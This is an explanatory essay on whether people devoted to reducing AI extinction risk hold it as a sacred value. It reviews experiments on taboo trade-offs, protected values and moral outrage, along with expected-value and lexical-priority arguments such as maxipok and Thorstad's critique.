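# Do people committed to AI safety treat extinction risk as a sacred value? The markers and the evidence

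## What sacred values are, and who is being asked about

In psychology, a sacred value is one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that its members consider it wrong even to compare it with ordinary goods such as money or convenience. Common examples are human life, honour, justice and the natural world. Researchers have looked for such values in disputes over old-growth forests, the sale of human organs and contested territory, where some people refuse to name any price.

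A newer concern, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, may belong on that list. Some researchers, donors and campaigners who believe this have given careers and money to preventing it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. People with this concern may weigh extinction against other things, as a health ministry weighs the cost of a vaccine against the deaths it prevents, and find that extinction nearly always matters more. Or they may find it morally offensive to make the comparison at all.

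### Sacred and protected values

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) gives the usual definition of a sacred value as any value that a moral community treats, openly or tacitly, as having an infinite or transcendent significance that rules out comparison with ordinary goods. The community need not be religious. Their examples include fundamentalists' faith in God, the liberal belief in racial equality and the libertarian commitment to individual autonomy. They also explain that the comparison itself offends because some relationships consist partly in refusing to set a price on them. For example, parents who calculate what sum would make up for the loss of a child have failed as parents, whatever figure they reach.

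Researchers who study surveys and cost-benefit analysis reached nearly the same idea, which they call protected values. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, described these as absolute values that people resist trading for others, especially economic ones, and proposed that they express rules about actions more than judgments about results. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, put the point in economic terms. A person has some exchange rate between two ordinary goods, which is the amount of one that would make up for losing a unit of the other. For a protected value, the rate is infinite. This makes it hard to add up preferences. If 999 people would each pay $50 to save a forest and one person calls it priceless, the average value of the forest is infinite, whatever the other 999 people answer.

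The two terms differ slightly, because a sacred value is part of a community's norms, while a person can hold a protected value that nobody else shares.

Two of the transactions that Tetlock and colleagues put to students, buying a house and buying the right to adopt an orphan, show how an observer could tell a sacred value from an ordinary one. A family selling a house turns down low offers and accepts a good one. A bigger house sells for more, and nobody thinks worse of a buyer for opening low. But if a stranger offered a family money for the right to adopt a child in its care, most people would refuse whatever the sum (libertarian students, whom such a market barely bothered, were the exception). This refusal to trade is the first marker of a sacred value. The second is insensitivity to quantity, which means judging a small violation to be as bad as a large one. Most people would hesitate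 to call the sale of one child a tenth as bad as the sale of ten. They would also be angry at the stranger for asking, even if no sale followed. Psychologists call this third marker moral outrage, by which they mean harsh judgments of the offender's character, anger or contempt, and a wish to punish or shun.

Strong feeling alone does not produce this pattern, since a person can care a great deal about a house and still sell it. Lim and Baron compared people in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. They found absoluteness, insensitivity to quantity and anger in all three countries, and concluded that protected values did not simply reflect how strongly people felt.

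A declaration such as "never, at any price" is also fairly weak evidence that someone holds a sacred value. Tetlock and colleagues point out that a community's official stance is a stated preference, which its members' actual choices may contradict. Baron and Leshner found that people often soften their claims that a value is absolute when an interviewer asks for counterexamples, or when the violation becomes small or unlikely enough.

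### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Whether a trade-off provokes outrage depends on the values being traded. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008) distinguish three cases in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when a job-seeker chooses between a higher salary and a shorter commute. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good. In one of their scenarios, the head of a village that has just suffered a severe flood must choose between better flood protection and improving the look of the village square. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a hospital has one donor liver and two dying boys who both need it.

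Hanselmann and Tanner found that a choice can disturb people more without being harder to make. Among 84 students at the University of Zurich, the taboo choices averaged 2.34 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, slightly easier than the routine choice at 2.89, although the students felt somewhat worse about the taboo choices. The tragic choices averaged 5.25. Sloman's explanation, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, is that a sacred value gives its holder a rule to act on, so they don't have to weigh the options. In a tragic choice two such rules conflict, and neither helps.

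Whether a trade-off counts as taboo also depends partly on how it is worded. According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people who react with outrage to a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. This makes debates about AI harder to interpret. For anyone who holds survival sacred, weighing extinction risk against company profits is a taboo trade-off, while weighing it against the lives of patients whom faster medical research would save is a tragic one. The same person could discuss the second trade-off calmly, and that would not show that they would trade survival for money.

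### The claim in terms of AI

If people committed to AI safety hold extinction risk sacred in the strong sense, they would refuse any added risk of extinction, no matter how much money or scientific and economic progress they were offered in return. They would rate a 0.1% risk and a 10% risk as equally intolerable. They would also be angry at anyone who proposed such a trade, whatever its terms.

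The middle prediction is the most demanding. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths and a 10% chance to 800 million, not counting future generations. Someone who weighs outcomes would see the second risk as a hundred times worse, while someone who follows an absolute rule against gambling with humanity would see both as equally forbidden. A person can also fit one prediction but not another. They might turn down every offer of money and still much prefer the smaller risk, so each marker needs its own evidence.

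Baron and Leshner also say that protected values apply to a person's own acts more than to outcomes. People who hold forests as a protected value say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. A close parallel in AI would be an engineer who refuses a job at an AI company while fully expecting an equally able engineer to take it. An engineer who cared only about the total risk would have to consider who would take the job instead.

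None of this bears on whether the risk is real. Sloman writes that cutting the use of fossil fuels has become a sacred value for him, to the point where he no longer believes in considering other material consequences. Whether the climate is warming is still a matter for measurement, as it was before he held that value. Likewise, the probability that AI will kill everyone would not change if every campaigner against AI risk displayed all three markers. A calm attitude wouldn't prove anyone right either, since people can calculate calmly from a bad estimate.

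Tetlock and colleagues found that some people reject statistics that offend their moral commitments. This gives some support to the objection that people with sacred values are poor judges of evidence that bears on those values. It is a reason to check their arguments rather than take their word, but it does not affect whether the arguments are sound.

### Who counts as committed

"The committed" here means people who work on, fund or campaign for reducing extinction risk from AI. They include researchers, funders, campaigners, and safety staff inside the companies that build the most advanced systems. These groups overlap. For example, the announcement of an online *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025) introduced one participant, Greg Colbourn, as a donor to and advocate for Pause AI, which campaigns for a global moratorium.

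But their jobs differ in ways that would affect the markers. A funder with a fixed budget cannot refuse all comparison, because the job requires weighing one way of reducing risk against another. A campaigner has reasons to sound absolute. PauseAI's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* explains that the group organises around a pause because a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand". Anger can also be a tactic. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes the writer Erik Hoel, who in 2023 advised AI safety advocates to copy climate activists and their "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Company safety staff have agreed to work for the firms whose products worry them. Some may have accepted a trade-off, while others may believe their presence lowers the risk.

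The groups also quarrel. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a PauseAI campaigner scolds members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for watching AI developments "like a spectator sport". Such anger could come from a sacred value or from an ordinary disagreement about who is being useful.

The best survey data are on researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Yet respondents generally rejected the view that alignment research should not go ahead if it might also make AI more capable. They would accept some chance of speeding up a dangerous technology to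 make it safer, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute rule against adding any risk. This is only a partial test, because the trade-off is between two effects on safety, not between safety and money. Berg and colleagues also found that respondents expected their colleagues to see safety work and capability work as much less compatible than those colleagues actually did, so insiders' reports of what "the community" feels deserve some caution.

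AI experts in general can't stand in for safety researchers either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed experts on whether people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3.2.

People who dislike AI for other reasons are another separate group. An illustrator may regard image generators as theft, a teacher may want chatbots out of the classroom, and a translator may fear for her job, all without any opinion about extinction. Journalists sometimes treat the two groups as one. Fortune (2026) called Pause AI and Stop AI "anti-AI groups" in its coverage of the aftermath of an attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but PauseAI lists drifting into being "anti-AI" among the dangers it designed its structure to prevent. The distinction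 matters because surveys that find moral opposition to AI have mostly questioned the public, who often object to the technology itself.

The public does not seem to treat extinction risk as a sacred value. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from any cause should be society's very highest priority, and 62.7% agreed. But when a separate sample of 251 ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Extinction risk can seem like an absolute priority when people are asked about it alone, but not when they compare it with other issues. This is compatible with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which concludes that campaign appeals to extinction may be a poor way to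 mobilise people.

### The missing study

Searches of the web, preprint archives and PubMed, a biomedical research database, found no study that gave people committed to AI safety a sacred-value test. Nobody appears to have asked them what they would accept in exchange for a small added risk of extinction and then measured their anger at the question.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, came closest. They recruited 71 people who named reducing existential risk, from AI or any other source, as their most important cause. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the first or second step down was worse. When the question didn't describe the future, 24 of 28 committed participants chose the second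 step, from 80% dying to everyone dying, compared with 50 of 213 people in a British public sample.

So committed respondents do see extinction as a special kind of loss. But Schubert and colleagues had them weigh deaths against other deaths, not against money or convenience, and did not measure anger at anyone who proposed a trade. If anything, respondents were making a comparison when they judged one gap larger than another.

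Polls about AI risk do not show whether people treat extinction risk as a sacred value. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at Harvard, reused the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement, which 70% of 1,001 American voters had agreed with in a 2023 poll. Someone could agree with that statement and still happily accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction in exchange for a cure for cancer.

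That leaves proxies, which are evidence collected for another purpose or from another group. Laboratory experiments show what the markers look like, mostly in students. Surveys and media studies record moral opposition to AI, mostly among the public. Some funders and researchers have written down what they would pay to remove a basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point) of extinction risk, and those figures are direct evidence about refusal to trade, at least for the people who wrote them. Readers' responses to a paper that openly weighed extinction against longer lives are evidence about outrage. Resignations and protests show what some committed people will give up, although people also make large sacrifices for things they would be willing to trade.

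## Why a very large finite value can look like a sacred one

Much of this indirect evidence consists of refusals, which are hard to interpret. Suppose an AI company offers the world $1 billion for permission to run an experiment that would add 0.01 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. A safety researcher says no at once. She may hold human survival sacred, or she may have done a quick calculation and found the offer far too low.

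### What a basis point costs

Under the expected-value rule, a person multiplies a possible loss by its probability and compares the result with the benefit on offer. If L is the loss from extinction and Δp is the added risk, she should accept a benefit B only when

B > Δp × L

With eight billion people alive, a 0.01% extinction risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Those deaths come to $4 billion at $5,000 a life, roughly what the most effective global-health charities spend to save one, and $5.6 trillion at $7 million a life. The researcher should refuse $1 billion at either value. At the higher value, she should also refuse $5 trillion, about a twentieth of what the world produces in a year.

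The $7 million figure doesn't depend on unusual moral views. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* takes it from the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses to judge safety policies. The department's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. Economists get such numbers by asking people what they would pay to cut their own risk of dying by, say, 1 in 10,000, or by looking at what people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work.

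So her refusal of $1 billion does not show that she treats extinction risk as sacred. An observer could learn more from other offers. If she prices a life at $5,000, she should accept $5 billion for the same basis point of risk, or $1 billion for a fifth of a basis point. If her exchange rate is infinite, then L is infinite, and so is Δp × L for any risk above zero, so she should refuse both offers.

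A finite value can also support very large demands. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion over ten years on pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Counting only American lives, and discounting heavily for the delay, they value that cut at $646 billion or more, so they think the US government should pay. But they also name a price that is too high, which someone who held survival sacred would find hard to do. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that achieved the same 0.1-point cut would be too expensive for the United States alone.

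### Lexical priority

A person can also put survival first without assigning it a numerical value. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words in a similar way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Huemer (2010, *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*) defines it as the view that some reason for action always takes precedence over promoting some lesser good, however much of that good is at stake. Someone who gave survival lexical priority would choose whichever option carried less extinction risk, and would consider money only if the risks were exactly equal.

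A lexical rule is simple enough to apply when outcomes are certain. Huemer objects that they almost never are, and that the rule has no good way of dealing with probabilities. A person could refuse any risk above zero, but nearly every action has some tiny chance of leading to nearly any result, so hardly anything would be allowed. In Huemer's example, a court with an absolute rule against punishing the innocent could never convict anyone. If the person instead applied the rule only when disaster was certain, it would hardly ever apply.

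The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose a regulator forbids any project that adds more than 0.01% to the risk of extinction, and weighs costs against benefits below that line. Two companies each propose a training run that would add 0.008% and promises enormous benefits. Judged separately, both runs pass, but together they add about 0.016%, which the regulator forbids whatever the benefits. The decision depends on whether the regulator counts the runs as one project or two, which seems a poor basis for decisions about extinction. Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) defends lexical theories against this kind of criticism and argues that they can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations.

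People who express absolute values don't always follow the strictest version of them. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as fatal allergic reactions or the extinction of wild plants. Some said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. Yet in 43% of those cases, they leaned towards approval when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they did so in 7.5% of cases. Baron and Leshner suggest that people may treat very low probabilities as zero. If so, a committed person who dismisses a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction could still hold survival sacred, and a test that used only tiny risks would miss this.

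### Future generations

The figure of 800,000 deaths leaves out everyone not yet born. For many people who worry about extinction, those lives make up most of the loss.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a civilisation spread through nearby galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay in getting there loses more than 100 trillion potential lives. He argued that avoiding extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce it by one percentage point. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes him as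 saying that reducing this risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for such utilitarians.

That sounds absolute, although ten million years for a percentage point is an exchange rate, and a finite one.

Bostrom also has a rule of thumb, maxipok, which he first stated in 2002, the year before *Astronomical Waste*, and restated in 2013. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The 2013 paper also gives a more modest estimate of what is at stake. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Each basis point of extinction risk then means a trillion fewer expected lives. Even at $5,000 per life, that comes to $5 quadrillion, or around forty years of world output, which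 is a finite price that nobody could pay. An observer who watched someone with this view turn down one offer of money after another could not distinguish them from someone with an infinite exchange rate.

Maxipok also has the form of a lexical rule. Someone who follows it strictly compares options by their chance of an OK outcome and uses everything else only to break ties. Bostrom did not present it as absolute, since he accepted that there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe. In 2026 he published a paper that weighed extinction against longer lives for people now alive.

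Offers of money can't distinguish someone who treats the future as sacred from someone who gives it a very large finite value, but a benefit on the same scale as the loss can. *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a future in which terrorists could use bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut that risk from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and make all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. If V is the value of a free future, keeping the present system is worth 0.99V in expectation and the world government is worth 0.95V. Someone who gives the future a huge but finite value should therefore reject the world government and accept the 1% risk, while someone who follows maxipok strictly has to choose the world government.

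### Objections to maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi think that maxipok depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If so, moving the world from the first group to the second is all that matters. They doubt that futures divide this way. An immortal dictator, for example, could run a stable global regime that was anywhere from terrible to splendid, depending on what the dictator wanted. *Beyond Existential Risk* makes the case at greater length and adds that decisions this century about the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems may also be permanent, and could make the future better or worse even without extinction.

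Some readers of *Against Maxipok* objected that a rule of thumb can't be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. One of them added that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. That seems a good practical reason to keep the rule, and people can accept it without believing that survival must never be traded off against anything else.

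David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* attacks the size of the numbers. Suppose that each century of human life has value v, and that each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries. At 20% it is worth only four, because humanity probably won't last long. If someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, r, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, where v is the value of one century, counting this century and everything expected afterwards. Multiplying the two cancels r and leaves fv, so even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one extra century of human life.

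On this model, a fixed reduction in extinction risk is worth less when the risk is higher. A one-basis-point reduction is worth about ten years of human civilisation if the risk is 0.1% per century, and about 18 days if it is 20%. The people most alarmed about extinction would therefore have the least reason to treat each basis point as priceless.

They can avoid this conclusion if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, because the expected future is then long and its value is again very large. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and thinks the support for it is weak. Some committed people believe something like it, because they expect a well-designed superintelligence to protect humanity from later dangers. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that nobody has to be confident of this. Even if the argument makes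 reducing risk by a percentage point a hundred times less valuable, the expected value of doing so is still far greater than that of short-term good works, unless the chance of ever getting the risk close to zero is itself close to zero.

How much a person would demand in exchange for a small increase in extinction risk could depend heavily on an empirical guess about the distant future. Two researchers with the same values could differ by a factor of thousands in what they would accept for one extra basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk, and the one who demands more might look like a zealot.

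Shulman and Thornley argue, on more political grounds, that the argument from future generations "overshoots", since a government that took it seriously would demand extreme sacrifices from people now alive for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation. Voters would reject such policies. They advise longtermists, by which they mean people especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. Anyone who took this advice would agree to forgo some reductions in extinction risk because they cost too much.

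### Other reasons to refuse

People can refuse a trade-off even if they don't place a very high value on what it would sacrifice. Baron and Leshner mention an argument, made by utilitarian philosophers since John Stuart Mill, that people should sometimes keep a rule without exception because they are so bad at recognising justified exceptions. Their example is terrorism. Most political terrorists have believed that they were serving the greater good, and with hindsight essentially none of them were right.

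This reasoning could easily apply to an AI company. The people who decide whether a new system is the safe exception have financial, competitive and reputational reasons to say yes. A researcher might grant that some gambles with a basis point of extinction risk are worth taking and still want a flat ban, because she doesn't trust anyone in the industry to identify them. Baron and Leshner offered this reason to 50 people, mostly students, as an explanation for their moral objections to other acts. The participants chose it in only 9% of cases. In 38%, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the act would be acceptable. People who study AI companies' incentives professionally might choose it more often, but nobody seems to have asked them.

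A refusal can also be a bargaining move. A union leader who says a pay cut is out of the question may accept one a month later. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators almost expect exaggeration at the start, and that some people falsely present their values as absolute to get a better deal, while others mean it. Likewise, a campaigner who publicly calls any risk unacceptable might settle for a three-year pause on AI development.

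Others object that the eight billion people who would share the danger have not agreed to it, and that most of the profit would go to somebody else. A man who goes skydiving every weekend can still be furious with an airline pilot who flies him through a thunderstorm to save fuel, however much fuel that saves. He would be satisfied only if he had been asked. With AI, though, nobody can ask eight billion people, let alone their descendants, so an objection about consent may work in practice like a flat prohibition. The objection also needs a lower limit on the risks it covers, because every driver exposes pedestrians to a small risk that they never agreed to.

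Finally, a person may believe that there is nothing to weigh. If a project itself has probability p of killing everyone, the world enjoys the benefit only if it survives, and the rule becomes

(1 − p) × B > p × L

For someone who puts the probability of extinction at 95%, a $10 trillion benefit has an expected value of only $500 billion, while the expected deaths come to 7.6 billion. Even at $5,000 a life, those deaths amount to a loss of $38 trillion. This person can refuse the trade while placing a very low finite value on each life.

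But this last case is ambiguous, because denying that a trade-off exists can itself be a sign of a sacred value. Baron and Leshner asked people to imagine being president of the United States and having to choose between cuts to pairs of government programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of laws against sweatshops. Participants could answer that "choices like this can always be avoided". On average they did so in 23% of cases when they had called both programmes protected, and in 12% when they had called neither so. Some of this may be wishful thinking, since denying the choice lets people avoid betraying either value. Baron and Leshner concede that participants may also have been right that such conflicts are rarer in reality.

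The statement "AI will kill everyone, so there is no benefit to discuss" could be an honest forecast or a way to avoid a painful comparison. An interviewer could ask the speaker to suppose that the risk was only 0.01%. If the statement was an honest forecast, the speaker can say what they would do at that level of risk, while noting that it is imaginary. A speaker who rejects the question may be protecting a sacred value, but may also suspect that the interviewer will quote the answer against them.

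### Hanson's view from a distance

The economist Robin Hanson has a theory of why people would avoid such comparisons. In *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, Hanson (2023) lists 68 features that writers have associated with sacred things and tries to explain most of them with two ideas. The first, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that sacred things bind a group together by giving its members something to see in the same way. The second is construal level theory, from psychology, which holds that people think in detail about what is near and in simple, abstract terms about what is far away.

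Hanson joins the two ideas in an earlier essay, *Sacredness as Unity Induced Abstraction*. When a member of a group makes a choice about something sacred, the others judge it from a distance, so the member must also view it from a distance to see it as they do. The whole group then reasons about its most important value as loosely as people normally reason about unimportant things. They trust their feelings and their experts, avoid calculation, and assume that sacred things never conflict. Hanson's favourite example is medicine, on which the United States spends 18% of its national income. By his reading, the last dollars buy almost no health, yet few people want to check. He concludes in *Sacred Talk* that people put more energy into whatever they treat as sacred but think about it less clearly.

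If Hanson is right, a community that held extinction risk sacred would work hard to reduce it but do little measuring. That description doesn't fit well with people who publish their probabilities of doom and debate them in public, and some of whose funders have stated prices for a basis point of risk reduction. Still, people can calculate how to reach a goal without asking what the goal is worth. Hanson also lists a preference for simple either-or categories as a sign of the sacred, and maxipok sorts every possible future into OK and not OK. This resemblance proves little, because Bostrom defended the division by arguing that likely futures may really fall into two groups, and his critics could answer that argument.

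Hanson's evidence is mostly that his two ideas fit a list of features he had already collected, which is weaker evidence than a successful new prediction. He may also underrate what a group gains by refusing to calculate, since people who never discuss a trade are hard to talk into a bad one. A theory of why groups have sacred values also can't show whether a particular group has one. Testing that would require varying the offer and seeing how people's responses change. The table lists the likely response under each explanation of a refusal.

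| Why the person refuses | If the risk shrinks | If the benefit grows | If the proposer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is sacred | Still refuses, but may treat a minute risk as zero | Still refuses | Is angry at anyone who names a price |
| High finite value, counting people now alive | Accepts once the benefit exceeds the expected loss | Accepts above some price | Responds the same, if the figures seem equally reliable |
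| High finite value, counting future generations | Accepts only at extremely small risks | Refuses any sum that the world could pay, but may accept a large gain for the long-term future | Responds the same, if the figures seem equally reliable |
| People judge exceptions badly | Still refuses, because the estimate may be wrong | Still refuses, and may grow more suspicious | Relaxes for a judge with no stake and a good record |
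| Bargaining | Holds out, then settles | Holds out, then settles | Softens in private or among allies |
| No consent | Objects until the risk resembles everyday ones | Objects unless the people at risk agree to the deal | Accepts if the people at risk propose it themselves |
| Doom is nearly certain | Would accept a small enough risk, but doubts that the real risk is small | Refuses, expecting nobody to survive to enjoy it | Reconsiders only for someone with new evidence about the risk |

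## Experiments that established the three markers

Psychologists have been varying the terms of such offers since the 1990s, in experiments involving endangered fish, donor livers and the borders of Israel. None of these experiments concerns AI, but they are the best evidence of how people behave when they hold something sacred, and of how often people who don't hold it sacred behave the same way.

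### Outrage at explicit trade-offs

Between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 students from campus political groups that ranged from a Rand-Hayek study group to the Spartacist Youth League. Ninety had views consistent enough to count as liberal (34), conservative (30), Marxist (14) or libertarian (12). The students judged five routine purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body organs and a stand-in to serve one's prison sentence. They said how angry and upset each purchase made them, and how cruel, irrational or crazy they thought anyone who would allow it. People defending a sacred value should want to punish those who tolerate an offence as well as those who commit it, so the students also rated a student politician who had refused to oppose funding for a campus group after it invited a speaker who favoured selling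 adoption rights.

On a combined scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones.

The four camps had different taboos. The libertarians hardly reacted to the sale of votes or organs, while the Marxists took more offence than anyone else even at routine purchases. Liberals objected to buying medical and legal services more than conservatives did. The libertarians' written comments suggested that they saved their anger for "moral busy bodies" who keep inventing harms to third parties as grounds for regulation. Twelve students are thin evidence, but the results suggest that a researcher could miss what one group holds sacred by testing it with another group's taboos.

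Tetlock and colleagues also looked for what they call moral cleansing. They predicted that merely considering a forbidden exchange makes people feel tainted and act to reaffirm the value it threatened. They asked the students how willing they would be to campaign against a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before reading about the taboo deals and half afterwards. Average willingness among liberals was 4.35 for those who answered before and 5.68 for those who answered afterwards. Among conservatives it was 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference among Marxists, who were keen to campaign, or among libertarians, who were not keen.

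The liberals and conservatives may have felt tainted, or a list of things that people might buy and sell may have made the ballot proposal look like a more serious threat. Tetlock and colleagues accept that either explanation, or both, could be right. The second applies to anyone who learns that a danger is greater than they had thought, so a burst of volunteering is poor evidence that the volunteers hold something sacred.

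Their next experiment varied how long a decision-maker thought. They gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, Robert can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that will save five-year-old Johnny, or spend the money on equipment and on salaries that would attract better doctors. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly. Others read that he found it very difficult and took a long time. The table gives participants' average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

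| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A boy's life or $1 million for the hospital | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One boy's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two children, but worse of him when he was choosing between a child and money. This was true even when he saved the child, Johnny, which most people approved of. Outrage was 1.51 if he saved Johnny at once and 3.43 if he agonised first. Participants were also most willing to sack or punish Robert, or to end a friendship with him, when he thought for a long time and then chose the money.

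If the comparison itself offends people, a longer one should offend them more. But cost-benefit reasoning could also explain the result. Even at the US government's lower figure of $7 million a life, a $1 million transplant is clearly worth buying, and an economist might wonder about a manager who found the decision hard. The story also tied slowness to difficulty, so participants may have been reacting to how tempting Robert found the money rather than to how long he spent on the comparison. The experiment would be more convincing with a sum so large that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favoured keeping the money.

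*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of people who, unlike the participants in the studies above, had something to lose. They were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in the survey. Some also said they would reject any trade, however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists", as Ginges and colleagues called them, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

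Each participant judged one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, a third of the settlers considered a treaty under which Israel would give up 99% of Judea and Samaria, an Israeli name for the West Bank, and a Palestinian state would be founded alongside Israel. Another third considered the same treaty with an added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the version given to the rest, instead of the money, the Palestinians would give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession did not change what Israel would get in practice, because Israel would take in no refugees under any version.

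People who opposed a deal without treating the issue as sacred were less angry about it and less supportive of violence against it when it came with an added benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutists, the settlers, students and refugees who held the issue sacred, were angrier and more supportive of violent opposition when the benefit was added. In two of the experiments the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, so the absolutists were not just objecting to being offered money.

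By contrast, the symbolic concession roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to about a quarter. It did this without making people noticeably more confident that the deal would succeed.

Absolutists may have reacted against the sweetener because they were more suspicious, since a generous offer can look like a trick to someone who distrusts the other side. Ginges and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to hold sacred values, so absolutists may have differed from their neighbours in this and other ways. But absolutist settlers reacted against the offer of $1 billion a year even though the money was to come from the United States, not from the Palestinians. The statistical tests were one-sided, which makes a significant result easier to get, though the main effects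 of the sweetener would also have passed a two-sided test.

Atran has since reported that he, Ginges and Medin found that offers of money or safety could also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians (quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts*, 2012). The effect also appeared for causes that did not begin as religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability, which makes it more plausible that a secular concern could produce the same reaction. The same team did this work, so it is not an independent replication.

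Outrage can also separate sacred from ordinary values within one person. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes a study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate. Participants rated their willingness to fight and die for various values, all important in their community, and then saw ratings that were supposedly typical of their peers. When their peers seemed less willing than they were, participants felt much more anger, contempt and disgust if the value was sacred. Yet they then lowered their own ratings about as much for sacred values as for the others, so outrage at other people's lack of commitment evidently doesn't prevent someone from moving towards their position.

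### Refusal to trade

Researchers usually find out who holds a protected value by asking people directly. Baron and Spranca devised a question with three possible answers. For instance, a person asked about causing the extinction of a fish species can say that she does not object, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer counts as holding a protected value.

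By this measure, protected values are very common. Baron and Leshner read 13 situations to 50 students in Philadelphia, who could call each one acceptable for a great enough benefit or never acceptable. The students chose "never" 57% of the time. Ninety per cent chose it for a company dumping trash in a local river, half for raising children's IQ through genetic engineering, and 28% for eating tuna caught by boats that kill many dolphins. Baron and Leshner's later experiment asked about genetically engineered wheat. When the wheat would give one eater in a million a stomach ache, people rejected it in 11% of answers unless it did no harm at all, even though the possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries.

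It is hard to believe that so many people would sacrifice anything for a clean river or to avoid an upset stomach. Baron and Leshner suspected that many had answered without thinking of exceptions, so the interviewer asked the students to imagine benefits that might justify each action they had ruled out. The students did so for 53% of their absolute answers but changed only 10% of those answers, so they often kept saying that no benefit could make an action acceptable after describing one that would.

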